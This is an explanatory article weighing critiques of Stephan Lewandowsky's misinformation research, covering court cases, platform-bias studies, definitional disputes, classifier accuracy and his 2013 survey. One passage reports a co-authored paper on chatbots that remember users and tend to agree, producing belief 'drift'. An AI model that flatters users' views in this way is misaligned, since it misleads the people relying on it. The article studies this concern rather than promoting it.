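# Criticisms of Stephan Lewandowsky's misinformation research and his replies

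## Lewandowsky's research and the charge that it serves censorship

Stephan Lewandowsky is a cognitive scientist who holds the chair in cognitive psychology at the University of Bristol. He first studied human memory, and his work on misinformation grew out of the laboratory finding that a falsehood can continue to influence people after they have read and understood its correction. In a typical experiment, volunteers read a report of a fire, learn that one detail was wrong, and still rely on that detail when they are later asked to explain the fire. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Lewandowsky did much of his work on it with Ullrich Ecker of the University of Western Australia.

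He then turned to falsehoods outside the laboratory. He studied why people reject climate science, often with the Australian researcher John Cook, and became the target of hostile campaigns as a result. He later studied vaccines, elections and the design of online platforms. On his University of Bristol staff page, *Professor Stephan Lewandowsky*, he describes his interest as the "pressure points" between online technology and human cognition, and says he works with policy makers, mainly at the European level. His regular co-authors appear together on a 2023 paper about democracy and shared knowledge, summarized in Nieman Lab's *How big a threat does misinformation pose to democracy?* (2023). Besides Ecker and Cook, they include Sander van der Linden and Jon Roozenbeek, who work on warning people about manipulation before they meet it ("prebunking"), and the Harvard historian of science Naomi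 Oreskes.

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intention behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone knows is false and spreads to deceive. Lewandowsky and his co-authors hold that this intention doesn't affect how the mind handles a falsehood but matters a great deal politically. Their standard example is the tobacco industry's long denial of the risks of smoking. Fact-checking means publishing an assessment of whether a claim is true. Content moderation is a platform's decision to remove, label, demote or leave up what users post. Much of the dispute over censorship is about how far fact-checking leads to moderation, and who is pressing for moderation when it does.

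### The charge

Critics of the field can point to a public record of researchers and officials working with social media platforms. In 2020 and 2021, two coalitions of American research groups, the Election Integrity Partnership and the Virality Project, logged misleading posts about voting and vaccines and sent some of them to the platforms for review. Officials were also in contact with these companies. Michigan Public (2024) describes all-day meetings and joint exercises between Silicon Valley firms and national security officials in the months before the 2020 election. Donald Trump was president then, which complicates any account that attributes the cooperation to the Biden administration.

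The contacts grew more forceful under President Biden. Justice Samuel Alito later wrote that a group of officials "continuously harried and implicitly threatened Facebook" over posts about COVID-19, according to Route Fifty's *Supreme Court rules that government can ask social media platforms to remove* (2024). The fullest list of examples comes from a federal district court's findings, quoted in the Missouri Attorney General's *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory*. The court counted at least 22 instances of White House pressure. It found that Facebook had responded to White House demands by reducing the spread of posts that discouraged vaccination but did not contain "actionable misinformation". It also found that the Department of Homeland Security had helped create a "pseudo-private organization" to get around doubts about its own legal authority, and that "virtually all" of the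 suppressed speech was conservative.

Critics argue that researchers supplied the list of posts and a scientific-sounding word for what was wrong with them, and that officials threatened the companies, which took the posts down for fear of regulation. They say this harmed one side of politics. Representative Jim Jordan of Ohio, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, calls this arrangement a "Censorship Industrial Complex". He subpoenaed several academics and called Kate Starbird of the University of Washington, a leading figure in the election project, to testify.

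Lewandowsky ran neither coalition. The charge reaches him because he helped build the field and has defended these researchers in print.

### What the courts decided

Missouri and Louisiana sued the federal government in May 2022. On July 4, 2023, Judge Terry Doughty in Louisiana barred much of the Biden administration from discussing the suppression of protected speech with the platforms, the two coalitions or the Stanford Internet Observatory. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, narrowed the order but still applied it to a wide range of officials, according to Talking Points Memo's *Supreme Court Uses Biden Social Media Case To Slap Down 5th Circuit*. The Supreme Court suspended the order that October and reversed the Fifth Circuit 6–3 on June 26, 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri*.

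The reversal rested on standing, the rule that a plaintiff must show a concrete injury which the defendant caused and a court can remedy. "We begin—and end—with standing," Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority, as quoted by the National Constitution Center. According to the Federalist Society's summary, the plaintiffs failed to show causation. The platforms had their own moderation policies, and most plaintiffs could not show that their posts had been removed because of government pressure rather than those policies. Even Jill Hines, an activist with the strongest case among them, had only tenuous evidence. Barrett also criticized the appeals court for relying on district court findings that "appear to be clearly erroneous", so the list in the Missouri press release should be treated with caution. The Court did not rule on whether officials had gone beyond persuasion to coercion.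 Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, would have ruled that they had.

No court has answered that question since. Trump issued an executive order against federal censorship on the first day of his second term, and in March 2026 his Justice Department settled with the states. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* explains that the resulting decree bars the Surgeon General and two federal agencies from threatening five named platforms with punishment to make them suppress protected speech. Officials may still pass on information and say that a post is wrong. The encyclopedia describes the ban as permanent, but Particle's *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media* says it lasts ten years and protects only the plaintiffs' own accounts. Missouri presents the decree as an acknowledgment that the Biden administration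 censored Americans. That acknowledgment is weak evidence of what happened in 2021, because it repeats the language of Trump's executive order and came from a government that already agreed with the plaintiffs.

In a separate suit, Hines and Jim Hoft, who runs the website The Gateway Pundit, sued the academics and their institutions directly. Doughty dismissed the case after three years. Masnick (2026), in *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed*, treats the suit with open contempt but quotes the ruling at length. Doughty found no evidence that anyone had flagged Hines's post to Facebook. He found 19 tickets, the coalitions' records of items they had logged, that concerned Hoft's website or its accounts. In some of them, the researchers recommended that platforms remove posts. Platforms variously replied that they were still reviewing the item, saw no violation, had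 already applied a label, or had "actioned" the post. None of the tickets showed what a platform did because of the flag.

Researchers did recommend removing political speech, and their defenders should acknowledge it. The claim that their flags carried government force and caused the removals has less support. Doughty largely accepted that claim in 2023, when he found that Homeland Security had helped create one of the research groups and barred officials from working with such groups. The Supreme Court then held that the plaintiffs had not linked the restrictions on their posts to government pressure, and Doughty found no proof of such a link in the suit against the researchers.

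The US government is now putting pressure on content moderation and misinformation research. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into "tech censorship". That April the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for misinformation research, and in December the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner closely associated with the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The damage to the field had begun by 2024, when the columnist Flam described researchers losing funding, facing subpoenas and watching their centers close. According to Masnick, litigation effectively shut down the Stanford Internet Observatory.

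### Lewandowsky's answer

Lewandowsky and six co-authors replied to Jordan in a 2024 paper, "Liars know they are lying". They object that the campaign violates researchers' free speech and that it rests on false assertions, a mistaken assumption that platforms are biased against conservatives, and a misunderstanding of what platforms do.

The false assertion they refer to is online critics' claim that Starbird and her colleagues had colluded with Homeland Security to censor 22 million tweets. The researchers collected 22 million tweets for analysis and flagged about 3,000 of them, or 0.014 percent, as possible violations of Twitter's own terms of use. This refutes the claim about 22 million tweets, but it does not settle whether the researchers were right to flag the 3,000. The small percentage is irrelevant to that question because it depends on how many tweets they collected. More relevant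 would be how many of the 3,000 Twitter removed, how many people those posts had reached, and whether an official was behind the request.

The record supports Lewandowsky well on the rights of researchers. Subpoenas and lawsuits have driven people out of misinformation research, and platforms have retreated too. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Michigan Public that the companies' 2020 announcements of cooperation with government would be "completely unimaginable" today. But a critic can accept all of this and still object to what the researchers flagged.

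Lewandowsky's evidence on platform bias is weaker than he makes it sound. He cites an analysis of Facebook during the 2016 campaign in which Fox News, Breitbart and the Daily Caller together drew 839 million interactions, against 191 million for CNN and 138 million for ABC News. Those figures measure popularity, and conservative outlets could get the most engagement even if a platform removed conservative posts unfairly. A study of Twitter's ranking algorithm bears more directly on how platforms treat content. It found that the algorithm amplified the political right more than the left, but it doesn't cover how platforms punish users.

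In their last objection, Lewandowsky and his co-authors point out that algorithms already choose nearly everything a user sees, and choose it to hold attention, which favors outrage. Jordan writes as if platforms were neutral until someone interferes. They compare the platforms to a supermarket that puts chocolate at the checkout, and argue that nobody would accuse the shop of suppressing preferences if it stocked celery there instead. This seems right about a company's own choices, but the comparison doesn't cover cases where a government tells the shop what to stock.

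In 2025 Lewandowsky also defended fact-checking when he answered questions about the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry. The University of Bristol's *Professor Stephan Lewandowsky features in Tech Policy Press* reprints his answers. He wrote that fact-checking "is counterspeech", the remedy Justice Louis Brandeis preferred to enforced silence, and that Facebook "gave liars a free pass" by ending its program. A published fact-check is speech, and calling it censorship is a mistake. But Doughty's ruling, in the passage Masnick quotes, describes a Facebook policy dating from 2016 of both fact-checking misleading election claims and demoting the posts that contained them. Brandeis's principle covers the fact-check but not the demotion, which Lewandowsky's reply does not address.

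### Who shares what, and whom platforms punish

Doughty found that nearly all the suppressed speech was conservative, from which one might infer that the platforms, or their advisers, were biased. The best evidence against that inference comes from outside Lewandowsky's group. Mosleh (2024), in *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, reports the results of a study that he and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and drew a random sample of 9,000, half of whom had used a Trump hashtag and half a Biden one. They recorded what news each account had linked to in the month before the election. Nine months later, they checked which accounts Twitter had suspended.

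Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group. The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites. The team judged quality using ratings of 60 news domains by eight professional fact-checkers. Since critics distrust fact-checkers, the team also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people and, by Flam's account, from a group made up only of Republicans. The Trump group had shared more low-quality links whichever ratings were used. Seven further datasets, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023, showed a difference in the same direction.

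A gap in suspensions cannot prove bias, because even-handed enforcement will punish one group more often if that group breaks a rule more often. The libertarian magazine Reason, which opposes heavy moderation, accepted that the findings cast doubt on JD Vance's complaints about the platforms. But the researchers acknowledge that the study does not prove fairness either. They knew which accounts Twitter had suspended but not which rule each had broken, and sharing a link to a poor news site is not in itself grounds for suspension. Their sample consists of politically active users during one tense period, so it does not represent conservatives in general.

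Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used no professional raters. They relied on Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write corrections and a note appears only if people who usually disagree both rate it helpful. Between January 2023 and June 2024, users proposed 218,382 notes in English on posts whose authors the team could classify by party, and 60 percent of those notes targeted Republicans. Among the 19,569 notes that won cross-party approval, the Republican share rose to 70 percent, or 2.3 Republican posts for every Democratic one. If Democratic note-writers had just been singling out Republicans, the approval stage should have shrunk the gap. Democrats also wrote more of the posts in a random sample from the platform, so the gap does not arise from Republicans posting more. But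 the sample counts posts, not views, and Republican posts may have drawn more notes partly because more people saw them. The ratio also depends on how one infers a user's party, and fell to 1.7 under one method.

Lewandowsky's own contribution, a 2022 study with Jana Lasser and others titled *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, tracked the links that members of Congress posted on Twitter. On one of the study's two lists of untrustworthy sites, such sites accounted for 5.9 percent of Republicans' links in 2016–2018 and 11.3 percent in 2020–2022, while the Democratic share fell from 0.8 to 0.3 percent. "Liars know they are lying" cites the same work to argue that the pattern is specific to present-day American conservatism rather than conservatism in general, because mainstream parties of left and right in Britain and Germany shared equally reliable sources.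 Mosleh, however, reports that conservative elites in those two countries also shared lower-quality links, which makes that conclusion less secure than the American result. All of this work assumes that someone can sort good sources from bad, which critics dispute on separate grounds.

### What his remedies would do to speech

*Disinformation Is the Real Threat to Democracy and Public Health*, a 2024 opinion piece by Lewandowsky and colleagues in Scientific American, says there are ways to make people harder to mislead "without risk of censorship". The abstract of "Liars know they are lying" also offers methods that "do not involve censorship", though the body of the paper covers a wider range of methods.

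| Measure he supports | What happens to the post |
|---|---|
| Prebunking videos and lessons in spotting manipulation | Nothing |
| Labels that rate the quality of a source | It stays up with a label |
| Friction, such as extra clicks before content appears | It stays up, but fewer people are likely to read it |
| Ranking algorithms that reward outrage less | It stays up, but may sink in the feed |
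| Removal of "unacceptable or problematic content, such as hate speech" | It disappears |

Removing content plainly does not fit the promise, though prebunking and labels do. The paper partly concedes this by recommending the gentler methods because they "side-step concerns about censorship". The opinion piece also cites bipartisan support for removing clear-cut falsehoods such as Holocaust denial. Lewandowsky could answer that a private company's own rules are not censorship, which is correct under American constitutional law, but he does not want to leave the matter to private companies. The paper calls for platforms to act "if prodded into action by suitable regulations", and praises the Digital Services Act for accepting a role for moderation while requiring openness about its rules.

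The supermarket comparison does not hold for regulation. The operative clause of the 2026 consent decree, quoted in the Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!*, forbids threats that make platforms "reduce" protected speech, "including through altering their algorithms". The decree exempts action under a statute, so it would not by itself stop Congress from passing a platform law. Still, it classes a forced change of ranking as a form of suppression, while Lewandowsky sees changing the ranking as good management. Both can be right, depending on who orders the change and what the penalty is for refusing. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can fine a large platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

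He recognises the danger in its crude form. The same paper lists countries that have outlawed "fake news", including Hungary and Singapore, and warns that governments use such laws against their critics. It says that perhaps the worst response to misinformation would be a fake-news law designed by Trump. The European act is very different from those laws because it does not ban falsehood as such. But he has not supplied a test for distinguishing regulation that merely prods platforms from regulation that pressures them to suppress lawful speech, and his American critics push hardest on this point.

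His recent work on AI relies more on disclosure and on habits of mind. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, considers chatbots that remember past conversations, adapt to the user and tend to agree. A user who leans towards a view asks a question slanted that way, gets a fluent and friendly answer, grows more confident and asks a narrower question next time. The paper calls the mutual adjustment "entanglement" and the slow, often unnoticed change in belief and conduct "drift". Accurate answers can also produce drift, so checking the chatbot's facts would not stop it.

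They propose instead to strengthen metacognition, or how people monitor and control their own thinking, at four moments. Before starting, users would decide whether the system is a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner, and commit to consulting an independent source if the decision has serious consequences. When an answer feels unusually smooth, they would ask for the strongest counterargument. Over days or weeks, they would take repeated rephrasing of one question as a signal to stop or look more widely. Before acting, they would make at least one outside check, in proportion to the stakes, and wait if the stakes are high. These routines restrict nobody's speech, but they are untested in this form. The paper offers a framework and a research agenda without a trial, and calls for studies of whether the benefits fade with repeated use.

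For governments, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest school curricula, independent audits, legally guaranteed access to data in a form that protects privacy, and compulsory reporting when a system encourages harmful behavior or amplifies extremist content. They do not expect AI companies to cooperate unprompted, and note that limited access to data held back social media research for years. Almost all of these measures would require companies to disclose information. The exception is a brief suggestion that policy could also regulate interventions built into AI systems, but they do not say what this would involve. Requiring chatbots to display their uncertainty would add information to an answer, whereas regulating which answers they may give would reopen the dispute over platforms, and the state's role would be harder to deny.

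## Who decides what is false: the conceptual argument

Every study of who shares misinformation, and every platform rule against it, depends on someone judging that a claim is false or a source unreliable. Some scholars doubt that researchers can make this judgment scientifically. In *We Failed The Misinformation Fight. Now What?*, the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics separates criticism of the field's definitions from criticism of its claims about how common misinformation is and what it causes. The definitions come first because researchers must decide which claims are false before they can count them.

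### The objections

Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024), in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, argue that the field has no reliable epistemology, meaning a method for establishing whether a claim is true. In their view, researchers trust their own sense of what is false or rely on fact-checkers and rating agencies, which often disagree with one another and may share a bias when they agree. Without an independent test of falsity, data showing that a trait predicts belief in misinformation would equally support the statement that it predicts belief in ideas the researchers "personally find objectionable". They cite Lewandowsky's 2023 paper on democracy among the research that finds conservatives more prone to misinformation, and suspect that such results partly reflect the researchers' own politics.

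They go too far in places. They argue that nobody would believe a claim if it were unambiguously false, but people may never see the conclusive evidence against it, or may hear it from someone they distrust. They also admit that a test of truth free of all bias may be impossible, so it is strange to require one of a single field. Their practical advice is better. A researcher who means that a claim contradicts a scientific consensus, or that fact-checkers dispute it, should write that instead of "false", and should explain what counts as a consensus.

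In *(Why) Is Misinformation a Problem?*, Adams, Osman and colleagues (2023) examine the concept through the history of knowledge. The accepted ways of establishing a fact have changed over the centuries. Merchants' double-entry bookkeeping helped give numbers authority, but in the early nineteenth century people still distrusted statistics as a rhetorical trick. Scientists had to agree among themselves that statistics counted as evidence. Adams and colleagues call this joint effort to interpret the world "intersubjectivity", and they think the internet has only made the public's version of it visible. They think alarm about misinformation comes from a fear that people are abandoning objective methods, but they find no clear evidence that this is happening.

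They then turn to the harm that countermeasures can do to liberal norms such as free speech. Authorities have turned to censorship before when the foundations of knowledge seemed to be shifting, as the Catholic Church did with its index of forbidden books after the invention of printing. This history is a good reason to keep verdicts open to revision. Piltdown Man, a fabricated "missing link", went unexposed for about forty years. But other scientists exposed the hoax with better evidence, so the episode gives no reason to doubt every present verdict.

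In *Information Deprivation and Democratic Engagement*, the philosopher of science Adrian Yee (2023) objects to leaving the judgment to experts. He points out that truth alone is a poor test of information. A statistical model is strictly speaking false because it simplifies the world, yet it can be very useful, while a true statement can mislead by what it omits. Judging the quality of information therefore involves relevance, moral consequences and other values, and Yee wants ordinary citizens to take part in a task that now falls almost entirely to journalists, researchers and officials. His argument is persuasive about which facts matter, but it doesn't follow that citizens can negotiate whether a virus spreads between people.

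In a 2023 Boston Review piece on a book by Sander van der Linden, the philosopher Dan Williams describes a dilemma in defining misinformation. If the term means plain falsehood, it covers very little of what most people read, because skilled propagandists usually avoid claims that anyone can disprove. If it includes anything misleading, it covers much respectable journalism, which reports unusual events and is often one-sided. MercatorNet's *Do conservative misinformation experts exist?* quotes an essay in which Williams calls the broad concept "expansive, amorphous, and value-laden" and says we shouldn't trust misinformation experts to apply it. He told Yascha Mounk in 2025 that the word groups together things that already have names, such as lies and bullshit.

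Lewandowsky counts misleading information as misinformation, so the dilemma's objection to broad definitions applies to him. He can fairly answer that even a small category may matter, since one lie about an election can do more damage than many trivial errors.

### Honest disagreement and the competence of crowds

In "Liars know they are lying", Lewandowsky and his six co-authors begin their reply by conceding that many disputes have no purely factual answer and that both sides can argue in good faith. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that helps American judges by predicting whether an offender will commit another crime. The news organization ProPublica accused the program of racial bias because, among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated Black defendants as high-risk more than twice as often as white ones. The manufacturer, Northpointe, answered that a given score meant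 the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

The data supported both sides. Suppose that 40 of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 30 of 100 in another. In either group, a high-risk rating means a 60 percent chance of reoffending, and a low-risk rating means 20 percent. To keep the ratings accurate, the program has to rate 50 people as high-risk in the first group and 25 in the second. Of the 60 people in the first group who do not reoffend, 20 then carry a high-risk rating, or 33 percent. In the second group it is 10 of 70, or 14 percent. Unless the program predicts perfectly, it cannot satisfy both measures of fairness when the groups reoffend at different rates. Lewandowsky and his co-authors conclude that neither side was spreading misinformation and that the choice between the two measures is one of values.

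They add the American debate over who should get COVID vaccines first. Government advisers favored essential workers over the elderly, partly because racial minorities were better represented among the workers. This distributed doses more equally, but later modeling found that prioritizing by age would have saved more lives in every ethnic group. Both examples illustrate honest disagreement, but they are easy cases because the parties could agree on the data and argue about the goal. Critics worry more about disputes in which the evidence is incomplete.

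Lewandowsky and his co-authors respond to Yee by asking who counts as an average citizen, whether a virologist is too "elite" to correct a claim about a virus, and whether a social media poll should decide if a new bird flu can infect humans. The first question is fair, and Yee needs to answer it. The other two do not apply to his position, at least as he summarizes it, because he asks for more citizen involvement and does not propose excluding experts.

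The evidence on crowds supports Lewandowsky's case. In a 2019 study by Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, the public's average trust ratings of news outlets came close to those of professionals, despite large partisan differences. Another study put the accuracy of crowd-written notes on COVID content at 97 percent. Lewandowsky and his co-authors caution that the crowd must be politically balanced, and that letting people choose what to rate can bring back partisanship. When those conditions are met, agreement between crowds and experts is the best answer to the charge that "misinformation" means whatever researchers dislike, because a balanced crowd is unlikely to share the experts' politics. The two groups can still make the same error.

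### Can software recognize falsehood?

Lewandowsky and his co-authors also reply that false content has measurable "fingerprints". They cite one study in which misinformation was less complex than reliable text and ten times more likely to rely on negative emotional appeals. Other studies found that at least three quarters of anti-vaccination websites use such appeals, and that conspiracy theorists write in more fearful language than scientists do. Software that combines many of these cues has classified items as true or false with over 83 percent accuracy.

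Williams denies that falsehood has any intrinsic marks. A claim's truth depends on the world, not its wording, and Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech appeals to emotion as much as anything does. Williams is right about truth, but cues such as emotional language can help predict falsehood without defining it. The real difficulties are where the labels come from and how many of the items are false to begin with.

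In *Machine Learning, Misinformation, and Citizen Science*, Yee examines where misinformation classifiers get their labels. These classifiers learn from examples that people have already labeled true or false, and their accuracy scores measure how often they reproduce such labels on new items. One team took the labels for its climate denial detector from 30 volunteers at Skeptical Science, the website founded by Lewandowsky's co-author John Cook. Another team, working on fake images on the Chinese platform Weibo, relied partly on Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. A classifier could match Xinhua's labels almost perfectly but have learned only what the Chinese government calls false.

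So a classifier trained on fact-checkers' verdicts cannot show that those verdicts are correct. Lewandowsky and his co-authors anticipate the objection that the data may be biased, and reply that the results hold across many sources and fact-checked collections. This shows that the pattern is not limited to one organization, but the organizations may still share a bias, as Uscinski and his co-authors warn. To rule that out, researchers would have to test the classifier on claims they can check without relying on fact-checkers, for example against vote counts or the results of later experiments. Yee wants a classifier's output to fit the "informational preferences and goals" of the people with a stake in it, but this solution is less convincing because those people may prefer to hear something false.

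Even with perfect labels, 83 percent accuracy is much less useful than it sounds. Suppose the software is right 83 percent of the time on both true and false items and, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 items are false. It would correctly flag about 42 false items but wrongly flag about 162 true ones, so about four in five flagged items would be true.

| | Flagged as false | Passed as true | Total |
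|---|---|---|---|
| False items | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| True items | 162 | 788 | 950 |
| All items | 204 | 796 | 1,000 |

The software catches 42 of the 50 falsehoods but also flags 162 true items, so only about one in five of its 204 flags is correct. When false items are this scarce, the software must classify more than 95 percent of both true and false items correctly for most of its flags to be right. The emotional cue has the same weakness. If negative appeals are ten times as common in false items as in true ones, and 5 percent of items are false, about two thirds of the items with such appeals are still true.

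The software can still pick out items for a person to check, because false items are far easier to find when they make up one in five than one in twenty. But the accuracy figure cannot justify removing or demoting posts automatically.

### Showing that someone lied

Lewandowsky and his co-authors then turn from misinformation to disinformation. They argue that if a speaker means to deceive, the audience can discount the claim without studying the facts in detail. They offer three ways to show such intent.

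Language analysis is the weakest evidence offered for deliberate lying. In one experiment, software was 67 percent accurate at telling honest texts from texts by people instructed to lie, while human judges were 52 percent accurate. The researchers knew who was lying because they had given the instructions, but they have no such knowledge about politicians. A model of Donald Trump's tweets classified more than 90 percent correctly, but it was trained on fact-checkers' verdicts. It therefore detected statements that fact-checkers called false, whether or not Trump believed them. Lewandowsky and his co-authors infer that Trump's falsehoods are at least not random or accidental. The result could also arise if he uses angrier language on certain subjects and makes more mistakes about them.

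Internal documents are much better evidence. Tobacco companies knew of the link between smoking and lung cancer in the 1950s and 1960s while they disputed it in public, and a federal court held Philip Morris liable under racketeering law. ExxonMobil's scientists projected global temperatures in the 1970s and 1980s about as well as independent academics did, while the industry spent heavily on denying climate change. The method is slow and needs files that companies rarely release willingly, but it compares what an organization knew with what it told people, without relying on a fact-checker's opinion.

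One can also compare public claims with what the same people admit in court, where lying carries penalties. After the 2020 election Rudy Giuliani, then Trump's lawyer, publicly called the result "an absolute fraud". Ten days later he told a federal judge in Pennsylvania, "This is not a fraud case." But a lawyer may believe an allegation and leave it out because he can't prove it, and that suit concerned whether voters could correct their mail-in ballots. Stronger evidence came later, when two Georgia election workers sued Giuliani for defamation. He conceded before trial that his statements about them were false, and they won $148 million.

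The case against Fox News is stronger. Dominion, a maker of voting machines, sued the network over claims that its machines had rigged the election. Emails and other documents from the suit showed that senior executives and hosts thought the claims were untrue while the network kept airing them. They also showed that the network's chief executive had told staff that fact-checking "had to stop" because it was bad for business. Fox paid $787.5 million to settle and acknowledged broadcasting false statements. This is strong evidence against the view that outsiders can never identify disinformation.

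### The contested middle

A lawsuit like Dominion's tells us little about claims that people, such as worried parents, share sincerely while the evidence is still coming in, because no emails will show that they knew better. The philosopher Eric Winsberg, in *Misinformation Mistakes* (2024), describes how people slide from clear cases to unclear ones. It is certain that COVID killed millions and that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but much less certain that the virus had a natural origin or that every COVID vaccine benefited every age group. Winsberg complains that writers on misinformation package certain and uncertain claims together, so that anyone who doubts an uncertain claim looks like someone who denies a certain one. He is criticizing a book by the philosopher Paul Thagard, not Lewandowsky's work, but the same risk applies to writing on misinformation generally.

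Adams and colleagues recount that many scientists at first dismissed some hypotheses about the origin of COVID as conspiracy theories and later accepted them as legitimate. In *What's wrong with misinformation?* (2026), Brian Martin finds a related problem in a 2020 survey by Jon Roozenbeek, van der Linden and others, who took their false statements from a World Health Organization page of "myths". One was that the virus was bioengineered in a military laboratory in Wuhan. Martin concedes that this differs from the theory of an accidental leak from a civilian laboratory, but a respondent who suspected a leak might well have agreed with the statement, and the survey would have counted that person as susceptible to misinformation.

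The kind of body that judges also matters. The court cases against Giuliani and Fox concerned specific statements, and their opponents could demand documents and challenge their evidence. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute similarly distinguishes a law against one particular lie, such as falsely claiming a military honor, from a "Ministry of Truth" whose staff would always need to find something to do. A platform's moderation team resembles the ministry more than the court, so success in court is weak support for platform moderation.

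Lewandowsky and his co-authors say that ambiguous cases deserve democratic debate, but they give no rule for recognizing such cases before the debate is over. The US National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) warns that loose use of the term "misinformation" has made the problem hard to understand, and it offers a working definition. That definition, discussed in *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Misinformation?* in Issues in Science and Technology, measures a claim against the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time. Someone must still weigh the evidence, but because the standard is tied to a date, a researcher can later change a verdict without claiming that the earlier one was certain.

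### Are the critics post-modern?

Lewandowsky and his co-authors discuss these critics under the heading "post-modern critiques". They trace the "alternative facts" of Trump's adviser Kellyanne Conway back to the philosophers Derrida and Foucault, who they say denied objective knowledge. They do say they are addressing the more extreme end of the academic criticism, and they accept that some disputes have no clear factual answer.

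The label is wrong for most of these critics. Uscinski and his co-authors complain that the field lacks an objective way to establish truth, but they do not deny that truth exists. Adams and colleagues write that they argue "from a realist, not a relativist, perspective" and add, "There are objective facts." Williams, in his argument against fingerprints, assumes that a claim is true when it matches the world. Yee comes closer to fitting the label because he calls the quality of information socially constructed and negotiable.

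Martin does draw on constructivism, the study of how social processes shape what people accept as knowledge. He faults researchers for explaining why people believe false things but not why they believe true ones. But he presents the need to explain both as a rule of method, which a scholar can follow while believing in objective truth. People inside the field make some of the same requests; *Misinformed about misinformation* urges researchers to state the assumptions that lead them to call content misleading. Lewandowsky and his co-authors group such critics with Conway, and so avoid the more useful question of what their own criteria are.

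### AI systems that judge claims

Software that labels posts inherits these problems. Current models may well beat the 83 percent that Lewandowsky and his co-authors cited in 2024, which would ease the base-rate problem, but a higher score against the same labels would not show that the labels were right. *Disagreement as a way to study misinformation and its effects* notes that AI tools for finding misinformation still depend on human-labeled data, and proposes measuring disagreement instead, which software can do without determining who is right. Its authors tracked negative language in letters to the *New York Times* from 1950 to 2022 and found a rise in disagreement from 2006. They reject relativism and don't treat all sides as equal. But their measure cannot detect a falsehood that everyone accepts, and it would rise just as much if people started objecting to a lie.

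A chatbot that answers factual questions must also decide what to judge. The National Academies report treats it as an open question whether to assess single claims or the larger narratives they form. Someone who asks a chatbot whether the authorities lied about COVID is asking about dozens of claims, some certain and some doubtful, and a one-word verdict would repeat the mistake Winsberg describes. A better answer would take the claims separately, give the evidence for each and its date, and distinguish what the evidence contradicts from what it has not yet settled.

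The developer of such a system also chooses whose judgment it learns from, and one choice can affect millions of answers. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* argues that citizens get trustworthy information through a network of people who pass on what experts know. When two fact-checkers disagree, a reader can compare their reasons. A single system that has learned from both verdicts may give one fluent answer that hides the disagreement. Developers could reduce that risk by showing the sources behind a verdict and letting outsiders challenge it, much as Dominion's lawyers could challenge Fox.

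## How common and how harmful misinformation is: surveys and exposure data

Once researchers have a standard for what counts as false, they can ask how many people believe falsehoods, how many see them, and what harm follows. Critics accuse Lewandowsky and his field of exaggerating the answers. The accusation against Lewandowsky himself predates the current argument about social media and goes back to a survey he ran through climate blogs.

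### The moon-landing survey

In *NASA Faked the Moon Landing—Therefore, (Climate) Science Is a Hoax*, Lewandowsky, Oberauer and Gignac (2013) asked why some people reject climate science. Between August and October 2010, eight blogs that accept mainstream climate science posted a link to their questionnaire. The team also approached five skeptical blogs, but none posted it. From 1,377 responses, the team removed 71 that shared an internet address with another response and 161 that were incomplete or gave implausible values, such as an age under 10, leaving 1,145.

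Respondents rated statements about the climate, free markets, the causes of AIDS and lung cancer, and a range of conspiracy theories. The team used a structural equation model to combine related answers into measures of underlying attitudes and estimate how those attitudes were related. Belief in unregulated markets was by far the best predictor of rejecting climate science, with a coefficient of −0.77. People one standard deviation above average in free-market belief scored 0.77 standard deviations lower on acceptance of climate science, other attitudes being equal. Conspiracy belief was a weaker predictor of rejecting climate science, with a coefficient of −0.21, than of rejecting the medical facts, where the coefficient was −0.55.

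Only 10 of the 1,145 respondents endorsed the moon hoax, according to a count by the social psychologist Lee Jussim that a reader quoted beneath dana1981's *Climate denial linked to conspiratorial thinking in new study* (2015). That is too few to support the paper's title. A hostile blog post, Climate Audit's *Lewandowsky’s Fake Results* (2012), discarded responses that looked fake and found one climate skeptic and four believers in climate science among the remaining moon-hoax supporters. The paper's statistical model, however, combined answers about a dozen conspiracy theories, so it did not depend on the moon question alone.

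Prank answers are also a bigger problem than Lewandowsky and his coauthors allow. They argue that insincere replies would only add noise unless a substantial number of respondents had coordinated. But someone who wanted to make skeptics look foolish would reject climate science and endorse every conspiracy theory, and several readers of a pro-science blog could think of doing so independently. When very few people sincerely endorse a theory, a handful of such replies can produce a correlation. The coauthors report that their results held after they removed potential outliers, which reduces the concern, but that check would not catch a careful prankster.

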